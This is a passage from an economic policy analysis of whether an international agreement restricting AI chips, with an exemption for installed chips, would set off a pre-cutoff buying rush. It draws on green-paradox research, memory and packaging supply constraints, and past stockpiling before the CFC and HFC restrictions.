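Sinn thinks the paradox has already happened. In April 2015 oil cost about as much in real terms as it had just before the price jump of May 1979, despite decades of growth in the world economy. He thinks this is because owners feared green policies and pumped faster. He also notes that Germany held less than 2 percent of the world's stock of lignite, a soft brown coal, but accounted for 17 percent of extraction, which he attributes to mine owners' fear of the Green Party. Neither fact is strong evidence, because many things affect the oil price over 35 years and Germany had other reasons to burn lignite, its main domestic fuel.

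In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) used the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, for what they describe as the first empirical test of the green paradox. The program became law on 15 November 1990, and its limits began on 1 January 1995 for 263 of the dirtiest generating units and five years later for most others. Coal owners therefore had four years' notice that their coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would be harder to sell. They had few other customers, because power stations bought more than 90 percent of the coal mined in the country.

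The theory predicted three things for those four years: cheaper coal, more coal burned and a higher sulphur content. Di Maria and colleagues tested the first using spot-market prices for coal delivered to each power station, allowing for the coal's quality. They tested the other two by comparing the older stations that the first phase would bring under federal limits with newer stations that already had to meet federal sulphur standards. The newer stations served as a control group because they had little freedom to respond to cheap coal by emitting more.

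In a 2014 study in the *European Economic Review*, the researchers found strong evidence that prices fell. Coal use did not rise measurably across the stations as a whole, but it did rise at those flexible enough to take advantage of the spot market. Sulphur content fell, contrary to the prediction, and some stations apparently used the spot market to buy cleaner coal. In states where regulators had to approve a station's plan for the new limits in advance, operators seem to have cut sulphur early as a precaution. They conclude that the mechanism may have operated but that market conditions and other regulation prevented a green paradox.

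The comparison between stations is more convincing than the price result, which depends on changes from year to year and can also reflect anything else that happened across the country at the time, such as the falling price of rail freight for coal. The muted response in quantities is less surprising given that state rules obliged power stations to meet demand and largely fixed their profits, and that most coal moved under contracts that lasted about ten years on average. Technology companies buying AI chips are much freer to increase their orders, so the absence of a rush among power stations is weak evidence that an exemption for chips would not cause one.

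The program gave the first group of stations their emission permits based on the fuel they had burned in 1985–87, several years before the law, so a station that burned more coal in 1992 earned no extra permits. The study therefore tests whether sellers rush to beat a limit, but offers almost no evidence on whether buyers rush to qualify for an exemption.

A more recent test, Norman and Schlenker's *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024), uses financial markets to study the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have set up emissions trading across the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but it never became law. While the outcome was uncertain, people could bet on the bill's passage in a prediction market. Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in the odds with the prices of oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at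 a set price on a later date.

Oil futures fell on days when the odds of passage rose, by similar amounts for near and distant delivery dates. This fits Sinn's theory, because a lasting fall in future demand should lower prices at every date, whereas the effect of an ordinary disturbance fades with time. The size of the response implies that passage would have raised the world's current oil consumption by an estimated 2 to 4 percent.

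This is better evidence for the fuel-owner mechanism than the coal study, because daily data make it harder for a slow-moving trend to explain the result. But it is evidence about prices, and because the bill failed, nobody could observe the extra consumption. Any estimate of it depends on how strongly buyers respond to cheaper oil. An effect of a few percent is also much smaller than a rush.

### Investors who stop building

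Like fuel owners, a company planning a coal-fired power station looks ahead, because the station must run long enough to pay for itself. If the station costs $1 billion and earns $100 million a year, the company needs ten years to recover the money, even without interest. If a rule will close the station after six years, the company would lose $400 million, so it does not build. This is the divestment effect, in which an expected rule reduces investment, and therefore emissions, before the rule begins.

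Bauer, McGlade and colleagues (2018), in *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies*, simulated both effects together. They used two models of energy and the economy and varied the strictness and start date of the future climate policy. Fuel owners did bring some extraction forward, but investors also withdrew from plants that the policy would make unprofitable. Under strong policies, the investors' response was larger, and emissions fell before the policy began.

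These are simulations in which investors believe the announcement and calculate its effects correctly. The word "strong" in the title also matters, because a weak future tax would leave most new power stations profitable and give investors little reason to withdraw. Still, the models include a fact that Sinn's argument leaves out, which is that burning fuel requires equipment that takes years to pay off.

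Alternatives to fossil fuel can have a similar effect. Van der Werf and Di Maria describe a two-period model by Michael Hoel in which investors can build clean energy capacity that starts producing before a future tax arrives. When extraction costs are low enough, a higher expected tax reduces fuel use now because the new capacity immediately replaces some of the fuel. When extraction costs are higher, the expected tax can increase fuel use now, as in the green paradox. Long-lived investment can therefore raise or lower fuel use before a tax arrives. It raised fuel use in the model by Smulders and colleagues, where households invested in general capital that used more fossil energy.

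### From fuel to chips

AI chips are like cars, which Sinn contrasted with fuel. Manufacturers make them in factories, and selling one today does not leave one fewer to sell in ten years. A chip company facing a limit in 2029 has the capacity to make a certain number of chips each month, not a reserve of chips that will lose its value on that date. Any capacity it leaves unused in a month is lost whether or not a limit is coming. Since demand for AI chips has been strong, the makers already have good reason to run their factories as hard as they can.

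Chips also store less well than oil. Oil keeps indefinitely in the ground, and under the Hotelling rule its price net of costs rises over time. An unsold AI chip loses value as newer models come out, so its owner wants to sell it quickly with or without a treaty. Sellers who feared a ban would sell some inventory faster, but inventories are small compared with an oil deposit that would last for decades.

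The fuel-owner mechanism therefore does not apply to chips, and the divestment effect may matter more on the supply side. A chipmaker that expects governments to limit production would hesitate to build a new factory or packaging line, which takes years to construct and longer to recoup its cost. This would not reduce output if the limit came soon after people began to expect it, because existing factories would keep running, but it could slow output growth if people expected the limit several years ahead.

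A related part of Sinn's argument does partly apply to chips. He notes that if only some countries restrict fuel, the world price falls and the others burn more. Similarly, AI chips that one group of states refused would be available to everyone else for as long as factories kept running at capacity. Chipmakers could later cut production, which is easier for a factory owner than for someone whose wealth is oil.

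A chip rush would also affect prices differently. Under the green paradox, sellers rush to sell and prices fall, and researchers looked for signs of this in coal deliveries and oil futures. Under an exemption for installed chips, buyers would rush to capture the scarcity premium, which would raise prices and lengthen delivery times. Someone watching for falling prices would miss the rush. Rising prices alone would be weak evidence of one, however, since ordinary demand for AI can also raise them.

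The distinction between weak and strong versions remains useful, with one change. In Sinn's basic model, every unit of fuel burned early is one that nobody can burn later. Chips installed before a cutoff don't use up anything, and under an exemption they add to whatever the agreement allows afterwards. But they do wear out. If a fifth of chips are lost each year, as in the earlier example, two thirds of an early surplus would be gone after five years unless owners could replace them. A rush would then be a mostly temporary problem if the harm came from the chips themselves. But a model trained on the extra chips outlasts the hardware, so a short burst of additional training could do lasting damage to the agreement's purpose, much as carbon dioxide stays in the air after a power station closes.

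If the MIRI proposal made developers hurry to finish training runs, that would also be the nearest equivalent to the savings that Smulders and colleagues describe. Developers would use computing power while it was plentiful to build models that keep their value afterwards, though they would need enough time to plan and complete the training.

The most general lesson is that investors, like those in coal-fired power stations, respond to an expected rule according to what it will do to the equipment they are about to buy. If an AI agreement would switch off old and new chips alike, buying chips shortly before it takes effect is a bad investment, and the divestment effect should dominate. The effect would probably be weaker than for power stations, because owners expect to recover the cost of a chip within a few years. A ban four years away might hardly affect this year's chip orders. It would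 do more to discourage data centre buildings and power connections, whose costs take longer to recover.

An exemption would give companies a reason to buy more chips before the cutoff rather than fewer. The size of that rush cannot be estimated from the climate studies, because Sinn wrote about owners selling fuel, not companies buying equipment, and the dirty power stations of 1990 could not earn permits by burning more. Buyers might also differ in what they expect. In the months before negotiators published their terms, one company might order as many chips as it could get because it expected an exemption, while a competitor cancelled a building because it expected a shutdown.

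## When an exemption makes building more attractive, and how large a rush could be

Both companies could be acting sensibly, given how each expects an agreement to affect the earnings of a chip bought today. A small model, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows which expectations would justify each company's choice.

### What an expected agreement does to the value of a chip

A chip earns r(t) in year t of its life. With probability p, an agreement takes effect after year 1. An exempt chip then keeps a share g of its use, from 0 if its owner must switch it off to 1 if nothing changes. Each remaining unit of use earns m times as much as before, because new chips have become scarce. In every later year, the buyer can therefore expect the chip to earn

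$$r(t)\,\big[(1-p) + p\,g\,m\big]$$

The bracket exceeds 1 only if g × m exceeds 1. The prospect of an agreement therefore encourages buying when g × m is above 1 and discourages it when g × m is below 1. The probability p changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

Suppose a chip costs 83 and earns 40, 30, 20 and 10 over four years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings are worth 83 today, so a buyer who expects no agreement just breaks even. The table shows what happens if the buyer sees a 30 percent chance of an agreement.

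| Expected terms | g | m | g × m | Value of the chip today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | – | 83 |
| All chips shut down | 0 | any | 0 | 69 |
| Partial exemption | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 82 |
| Full exemption | 1 | 2 | 2 | 97 |

The shutdown row shows the divestment effect for a single chip. Under the partial exemption, the owner earns 50 percent more per unit of use but loses 40 percent of the use, and ends up slightly worse off. An exemption that allowed inference but not training could easily have this result, so having an exemption isn't enough to set off a rush.

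A buyer who is unsure of the terms can use the average of g × m. If full exemption with m = 2 and complete shutdown seem equally likely, the average is 1, and the buyer has no reason to hurry or hold back.

An agreement could come close to doubling a chip's later earnings. In the example, the chip's earnings fall from 40 to 10 largely because better chips keep arriving. If an agreement stopped that and the chip went on earning 40 a year, its discounted earnings after the first year would be 1.94 times what they would otherwise have been. The market is also already tight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent by May, in a year when supply was growing fast. But training accounts for much of the demand for chips, and a ban on large training runs would remove that demand. A strict enough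 ban could leave so many chips competing for inference work that m fell below 1.

### Who gets the premium

A rush makes exempt chips less scarce, which weakens the incentive to build more. If total earnings from exempt chips stay the same regardless of their number, and early buyers enlarge the exempt stock by 10 percent, m falls from 2 to about 1.8 and the value of a chip falls from 97 to about 95. The stock would have to double before the incentive disappeared, so this effect does little to limit a small rush and is strong only for a very large one.

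Companies that already own many chips would have less incentive to add more. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google alone had about a quarter. Under the same assumption, a quarter of what an extra chip earned Google under the agreement would come from the earnings of chips it already owned. An m of 2 would be worth only 1.5 to Google, and the chip would be worth 90 instead of 97. A newcomer with no chips would have the full incentive, although it would probably find it harder to get chips in a shortage.

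Chipmakers would also take part of the premium. If factories cannot raise output, buyers bid the price up from 83 towards 97. The gain then goes to Nvidia and its suppliers, and the number of chips barely changes.

A chip also earns nothing until the buyer has somewhere to plug it in. If it sits in a warehouse for the first year, it then earns 30, 20 and 10, like any other chip of its age. Even with a 30 percent chance of a full exemption and m at 2, it is worth only 61 today, well below its price. The purchase would be profitable only if the buyer put the chance of an agreement at 78 percent or more. Hoarding unpowered chips therefore makes sense only for a buyer who is nearly certain of the terms or expects a much higher scarcity premium.

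### Governments that want a reserve

This model doesn't cover a government that wants a hidden reserve of chips, because it would have a reason to stockpile even without an exemption. A strict agreement might strengthen that reason, since the ability to train or run forbidden models is most valuable when other states have given it up.

The number of chips involved could be small. A government would need up to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, by Barnett's estimate. At the 2025 price of an H100, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. They would be half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of that year, too few to notice in sales estimates whose high end is twice the low end.

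Such a reserve would be easier to notice in a country with fewer chips. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter post on the chip industry. A reserve of 100,000 would be about 9 percent of the 2025 total. But that total leaves out smuggled chips, which are well suited to a reserve because, as Barnett notes, they may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records.

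A state can end up with a reserve of chips without having planned to cheat. Barnett points out that states may already have many AI chips in secret military data centres and may refuse to let inspectors count them. Even a state with nothing to hide would have to prove that to its rivals, and a state that suspects a rival of stockpiling has a reason to stockpile too. This argument is based on incentives and isn't evidence that any government has begun stockpiling.

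### How many more chips could factories make?

AI chip production depends on the supply of processors (logic dies), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic.

Those shares put a rough ceiling on a sudden rush. AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers. But they already take 90 percent of the memory supply, so buying the rest would give them at most 11 percent more. There is a little more room in packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' share at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded in 2025, which would allow an increase of 18 to 25 percent if no one else got any. Since every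 chip needs both memory and packaging, memory sets the limit. Designers could make more chips from the same supply by putting less memory in each one, for example the 141 gigabytes in Nvidia's older H200 rather than the 288 in its B300, but those chips would be worse at running large models.

More memory will be hard to find for several years. Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4, its newest generation, that it will make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), and its long-term contracts cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity. SK Hynix has signed such contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle* reports that SK Hynix regards its output as practically reserved until 2029, counting deals still under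 negotiation. Memory makers profit when customers believe in a shortage, so their forecasts for 2030 deserve some doubt. The signed contracts are firmer evidence, and buyers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Memory makers are already converting lines from ordinary computer memory to HBM, which leaves less memory for phones and laptops. But Samsung expects HBM supply to stay tight, because each new generation uses larger dies and more layers.

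Packaging capacity is growing much faster. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's capacity at just over 106,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. But customers have already claimed most of the increase. The research firm DIGITIMES expects them to want an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, a Taiwanese news report. If capacity rose steadily from 106,000 to 227,000, it would average about 167,000, which is less than that demand.

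TSMC also couldn't add much more packaging capacity at short notice, because its suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver the equipment, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). DIGITIMES expects two other packaging companies, ASE and Amkor, to handle 5.5 times as many wafers of this kind in 2027 as in 2026, mostly for server processors that would otherwise compete with AI chips for TSMC's lines.

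New chip factories take longer still. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output (quoted in Nenni, *TSMC to Elon Musk*, 2026). Some are already close to opening. One in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and another in Taiwan in early 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026). Wei said that TSMC was already bringing factory schedules forward as far as it could (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), so an expected cutoff could hardly speed them up much more.

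TSMC's forecasts suggest how much a chipmaker can exceed its plans when demand is exceptional. In January 2026 it expected revenue to grow by close to 30 percent that year, and by October it expected 44 percent, which means about 11 percent more revenue than it first forecast. Output probably exceeded plans by less than that, because higher prices may explain part of the difference and companies tend to forecast cautiously. Still, 11 percent is close to the ceiling that memory implies.

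### From order to working chip

Manufacturing time limits a late rush even if capacity is available. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about eight weeks before. The buyer then has to install the chip, which CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 took about three months, though by the end of that year it had cut the time to weeks. Making and installing a chip therefore takes roughly five to seven months, in line with the six months assumed in the earlier timeline. A buyer who did not know the cutoff date would also have to guess whether there was still time.

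Testing may lengthen the wait. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

Electricity is the other obstacle. In September, an insurance executive told Fortune (2026) that data centre developers typically ask for power within two years. American power projects that started operating in 2025 had taken a median of five years from the first request. In northern Virginia, the utility Dominion has warned that connecting a large data centre may take up to seven years, according to Fortune (2025). The same article described finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty for lack of power.

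These delays have not stopped the expansion. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that spending by the largest data centre developers would grow much more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, partly because of the grid. But by May, according to Epoch AI, the large cloud companies were planning to increase spending by about 70 percent, a similar rate to the year before. Some developers avoid the grid, as Oracle does by burning gas on site. So power probably affects where chips go and how long they wait more than how many chips companies buy.

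Installation time would matter more under a rule that exempted only working chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. An agreement that counted delivered chips would then have exempted 25 to 67 percent more capacity than one that counted only chips in operation. The range is wide because nobody knows the true delay, but even 25 percent is more than any rush the memory supply would allow.

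Companies may also run short of money. Epoch AI expects global AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and this spending already absorbs most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. A 20 percent increase would cost up to $200 billion more, and companies have begun issuing bonds to cover what they cannot pay from cash flow.

These limits depend on ordinary demand staying strong. By late October, shares in SK Hynix had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If spending did slow, factories would have unused capacity, and buyers who expected an exemption could fill it quickly and perhaps cheaply.

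Developers who only wanted to finish training runs before a cutoff could rent existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers had less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, which left plenty for them to rent from others. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. An exemption for existing models could cause a rush of this kind, which would produce more trained models without adding to the stock of chips.

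### A rush compared with a late cutoff

The effect of extra shipments on the exempt stock depends on how fast the stock is growing anyway. If it grows by a factor G each year, then shipping a fraction x more chips than usual during the year before the cutoff enlarges it by

$$x\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

while moving the cutoff back by d years enlarges it by

$$G^{d}-1$$

According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and the current growth in spending implies that it will grow by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. Assuming that it doubles each year is therefore cautious.

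| Change | Stock doubles each year | Stock triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more shipments for a year | +5% | +7% |
| 20 percent more shipments for a year | +10% | +13% |
| Cutoff three months later | +19% | +32% |
| Cutoff six months later | +41% | +73% |

Given the memory shortage, 10 percent more shipments is a plausible size for a rush in the next year or two, and 20 percent is probably near the top of the range. The smaller rush would add as much to the stock as three or four weeks of ordinary growth, and the larger one as much as six or seven. With a longer anticipation window, manufacturers could add memory lines and packaging equipment, which would make a larger rush possible. But ordinary growth would also compound for longer. Over the 18-month window of the earlier timeline, a stock that doubles each year would grow 2.8-fold without any rush, and one that triples each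 year would grow 5.2-fold.

Most exempt chips would therefore be ones that companies would have bought anyway. If negotiators spent three extra months perfecting a clause to prevent a 10 percent rush, ordinary growth during the delay would leave more chips exempt than if they had accepted the rush and signed. A limit on production during the talks would curb that growth as well as the rush. The exemption also gives chip owners a reason to lobby for a later cutoff, which could add more exempt chips than any extra orders they could place.

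A rush could change who gets the chips even if chipmakers can't raise output. Chips bought in the rush would leave fewer for other buyers, so a country whose companies paid more or signed contracts earlier could reach the cutoff with a larger share. Its rivals might object to that even if the worldwide total were no higher than expected.

### Ageing chips and better software

Retirements hardly affect the stock while it is growing quickly, because most chips are new, but they matter a great deal after the cutoff. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. One way to model that is to assume, as in the earlier examples, that the stock loses a fifth of its chips each year. Another is to assume that every chip works for exactly four years. If the stock had been tripling each year, about two thirds of it would be less than a year old at the cutoff. About 98 percent of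 the stock would still work a year later, 90 percent after two years and 68 percent after three, and the rest would fail during the fourth year.

Real chips would fail less uniformly, and owners would probably keep them longer than they do now. Companies retire many chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but they would have less reason to do so if they couldn't buy newer ones. Some American utilities similarly kept old power stations when new ones faced stricter rules.

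Better software counteracts this decline. A software gain of 1.25-fold a year would offset the loss of a fifth of the chips each year, and Barnett's lowest estimate is threefold. But those gains came while computing power was growing rapidly. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a freeze on chips should slow software progress too.

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, gives some idea of how much. In the default run of an exercise from early 2026, AI systems took over programming from human engineers in 2030. When computing power for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, this happened in 2039, about twelve years after the stop instead of three. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, it happened in March 2031, only about a year later than in the default run.

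The first result rests on the model's assumption that ten times as much computing power for experiments multiplies research effort by 2.5. At growth of two- to threefold a year, computing power raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 annually, while growth in human labour raises it by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Computing power therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. When computing power stops growing, software progress gradually slows towards 30 percent of its former pace, averaging about half that pace over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop getting larger, which roughly doubles the delay again.

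The arithmetic is correct, but its inputs come from interviews, surveys and one forecaster's judgement. The simplified reasoning does not account for AI systems that speed up research. The exercise also assumes that computing power stays constant, although exempt chips would gradually fail.

The next table combines software progress, starting from Barnett's lowest estimate, with the loss of a fifth of the chips each year. It shows, as a multiple of the original stock, how much computing power a developer would have needed at the cutoff to match what the surviving chips can train later. At half pace, software efficiency takes two years to triple.

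| Software progress | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 30 percent of the former pace | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Half the former pace | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Full pace (threefold a year) | 2.4 | 14 | 80 |

Even if software progress slowed to 30 percent of its former pace, it would more than make up for the chips that fail. An exempt stock of chips would lose capability only if restrictions on research held software progress below 1.25-fold a year, or if chips failed much faster than they seem to. The same applies to a government's hidden reserve. Restrictions on published research might slow its growth in capability, but inspectors could not limit the reserve directly.

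Software improves the extra chips from a rush as much as the rest, so a stock that is 10 percent too large stays 10 percent too large. The AI Futures exercise can be used to make a crude conversion of that excess into time. In the exercise, stopping growth in 2029 instead of 2027 brought automated programming forward by about eight years, or four months for every month of delay. At that average rate, a rush equal to three or four weeks of ordinary growth would bring automated programming forward by 12 to 16 weeks. The true figure is probably lower, since a rush adds only chips, while a later cutoff also gives researchers more time to improve software before the freeze.

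## Buying before the bans on CFCs and other refrigerants

Restrictions on refrigerant gases give more direct evidence than carbon limits, because companies knew in advance that anything they bought by a certain date would be exempt. Governments have restricted two families of these gases. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced them in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not, but most trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

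Buying early, or pre-buying, can benefit a company in two ways. The company can stockpile the gas and use or sell it once supply is short. It can also raise its baseline, the recorded quantity from which governments will calculate its allowance. Raising the baseline on purpose is called baseline inflation. A company can use a stockpiled tonne only once, but a tonne added to the baseline increases its allowance every year until the limit reaches zero.

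The table gives the anticipation window in each case, which closes on the last day that acting early could earn the main reward.

| Restriction | Window | Baseline years | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol limits on CFCs | March 1985 to December 1986 | 1986 | A larger allowance |
| End of US CFC production | February 1992 to December 1995 | None needed | A stock of gas |
| EU limits on HFCs | November 2012 to December 2014 | 2009–2012 | A stock of gas |
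| US limits on HFCs | December 2020 to December 2021 | Mainly 2011–2013 | A stock of gas |
| Kigali Amendment limits on HFCs in China and most developing countries | October 2016 to December 2022 | 2020–2022 | A larger allowance |

### The Montreal Protocol and the year 1986

A United Nations working group began talks on ozone in 1982. In March 1985, 43 countries met in Vienna and agreed to negotiate a binding treaty in 1987. The resulting Montreal Protocol was adopted in September 1987. According to a White House summary from the 1990s, it originally required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998.

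Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, more than eight months after the end of its baseline year, 1986. Producers who waited for the text could therefore no longer raise their baselines. A producer who expected limits after the Vienna meeting in March 1985 had 21 months to increase output, but had to guess which year would count.

World production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 percent a year between 1974 and 1982, then grew by about 6 percent a year until 1987. Those rates imply that output rose from roughly 610,000 tonnes in 1982 to 770,000 in 1986. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) tested whether the expected treaty contributed to this growth.

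They treated the world as two players, the United States and the other countries they had data for, mostly western Europe and Japan. Each player chose its output partly in response to the other's. Using annual figures for 1958 to 1987, and controlling for national income and the price of oil, they estimated how many extra tonnes each player produced when the other produced one more.

| Response to one extra tonne from the other side | 1958–74 | 1975–82 | 1983–87 |
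|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Auffhammer and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour added about 200,000 tonnes to world output in the four years before the treaty, or about 7 percent of production in that period. On their reading, European producers raised output to get a better baseline. American producers held back, perhaps because they were further ahead in developing substitutes.

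But the 200,000 tonnes measure the change since 1958–74, when nobody knew that CFCs harmed ozone. Most of that change had happened by 1975–82, before the talks could have caused it. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute this earlier part to the American ban on most CFC aerosols, which did not apply to European factories. The further shift in 1983–87 is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the estimates. Measured from 1975–82, the extra output would have been a small fraction of 200,000 tonnes.

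The estimates also imply, implausibly, that in the last period one extra American tonne would lead to 1.78 tonnes elsewhere, which would lead to another 1.03 tonnes in the United States, and so on without end. The equations probably capture, in part, demand that was growing on both sides of the Atlantic. The study is therefore weak evidence of baseline inflation, though it doesn't rule it out. Auffhammer and colleagues add that European firms could have raised production "on paper", which would have raised a baseline just as well and cost much less.

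Any inflation of baselines soon stopped mattering, because a larger baseline increases a 50 percent allowance but has no effect on an allowance of zero. DuPont, one of the largest producers, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then amended the treaty in 1990 and 1992 so that developed countries would end nearly all production by the start of 1996.

### Article 2(6) and unfinished plants

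The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made one exception to the 1986 record. Article 2(6) let a developed country add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 figure. To qualify, the plant had to be under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and national legislation had to provide for it before 1 January 1987. The country also had to complete the plant by the end of 1990 and keep national consumption at or below 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

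The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new CFC plants. The ceiling allowed the country, with about 280 million people, to consume up to 140,000 tonnes a year.

The contract deadline alone would have encouraged companies to sign contracts in the last weeks of the talks. The legislation test prevented this because its deadline had passed months earlier, and a published law is hard to backdate. The completion date stopped countries from extending old projects indefinitely, and the consumption ceiling limited the damage if the other tests failed.

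An agreement on AI chips could apply all four conditions to half-built data centres. The legislation test would be the hardest to adapt, since private companies don't need a law to build a data centre. A building permit or power contract signed before the talks might replace it, but developers often apply for more power than they will use, so either document would be weaker evidence than a state plan was.

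### CFC-12 and American cars

In February 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop CFC production by the end of 1995. That gave companies almost four years to stockpile CFC-12, the gas in most car air conditioners. The ban covered new production and imports, so companies could keep selling gas they already had.

The US government wanted a stock of CFCs. DuPont planned to stop production a year early, but in December 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked it to continue through 1995 because the agency feared that car owners would run short. A federal tax made large stocks expensive to hold. ILSR's *CFC Phaseout* says the tax began at about twice the price of the gas.

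The tonnage that companies had stored by the end of 1995 is uncertain, because private firms did not have to publish their inventories. The stock and recycled gas supplied older cars for years, although at much higher prices and alongside a trade in smuggled CFC-12. Demand shrank as drivers scrapped those cars or converted them to an HFC. The stock postponed the shortage without weakening the ban, because new cars already used the substitute.

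### Europe doubles its imports

The European Commission proposed limits on HFCs in November 2012. The EU adopted them on 16 April 2014, and importers needed quotas from 1 January 2015. The EU based those quotas on sales in 2009–2012, so HFCs imported in 2014 did not increase an importer's quota and could only be used or stored.

Companies imported 122,781 tonnes of bulk HFCs into the EU in 2014, just over 90 percent more than in 2013, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). The amount of gas available within the EU rose by only about 50 percent, because European factories made less and exports grew.

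The agency gives three reasons for the jump. Companies had an incentive to store gas before the limit, and newcomers had a further incentive because they would receive only small quotas. Some importers may also have reported for the first time because the new law made them aware of an old duty to report, in which case part of the increase was in reporting and not in imports. EFCTC (2016), an association of fluorocarbon producers, mentioned suggestions that importers had brought in tens of thousands of tonnes before the limit, and called for early checks. Its members had a commercial interest in those checks because the stored gas competed with their own sales.

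Importers did little of this stockpiling early on. The International Institute of Refrigeration reports in *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs* that bulk imports of HFCs fell from 2010 to 2013. The Commission's proposal was public throughout 2013, but the rush came only in the year the law became certain. Importers could wait because Chinese factories could supply them within months.

Companies also kept much of the gas for longer than a year. Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reports that bulk imports of all fluorinated gases in 2015 were 40 percent below the 2014 peak, but that was still about 15 percent above 2013. Importers had good reason to keep using their quotas while they had gas in storage. They could not carry an unused quota into the next year, and the law recalculated each company's share from its sales since 2015, so a company that used its stock instead of importing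 would have lost some of its future quota.

According to the International Institute of Refrigeration, the stockpile was believed to be the reason prices had not risen as many experts had predicted. Prices then climbed steeply in 2017 and 2018, when companies were preparing for a cut in the limit to 63 percent of the baseline. The rush to buy had delayed the shortage by perhaps two or three years.

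### The American rush of 2021

Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act on HFCs in late December 2020, and importers needed allowances from 1 January 2022, so they had about a year to import without them. The Act calculated its baseline mainly from the years 2011–2013, and EPA based each established company's share on its record between 2011 and 2019. As in Europe, importing early could therefore build up a company's stock but could not earn it allowances.

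EPA's *GHGRP Data Relevant to the AIM Act* gives its figures in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the weight of each gas multiplied by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide.

| Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 148 | 144 | 309 |
| Exports | 68 | 63 | 36 |
| Net supply to the US market | 314 | 309 | 461 |

Imports had been flat for three years, so the increase in 2021 was not a recovery from the pandemic. By weight, imports rose by roughly 40,000 tonnes. Imports of HFC-125 rose by about 21,000 tonnes and HFC-134a by about 10,000, while HFC-32 fell by about 7,000. Most of the rest was probably HFC-143a, which would add some 18,000 tonnes.

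Importers chose these gases because the new allowances would count warming effect rather than weight. A tonne of HFC-143a would use up 4,470 allowances and a tonne of HFC-32 only 675, so it made sense to store the first and put off buying the second. If an agreement limited AI chips by H100-equivalents, buyers would similarly have most reason to get the newest and most powerful models before the cutoff.

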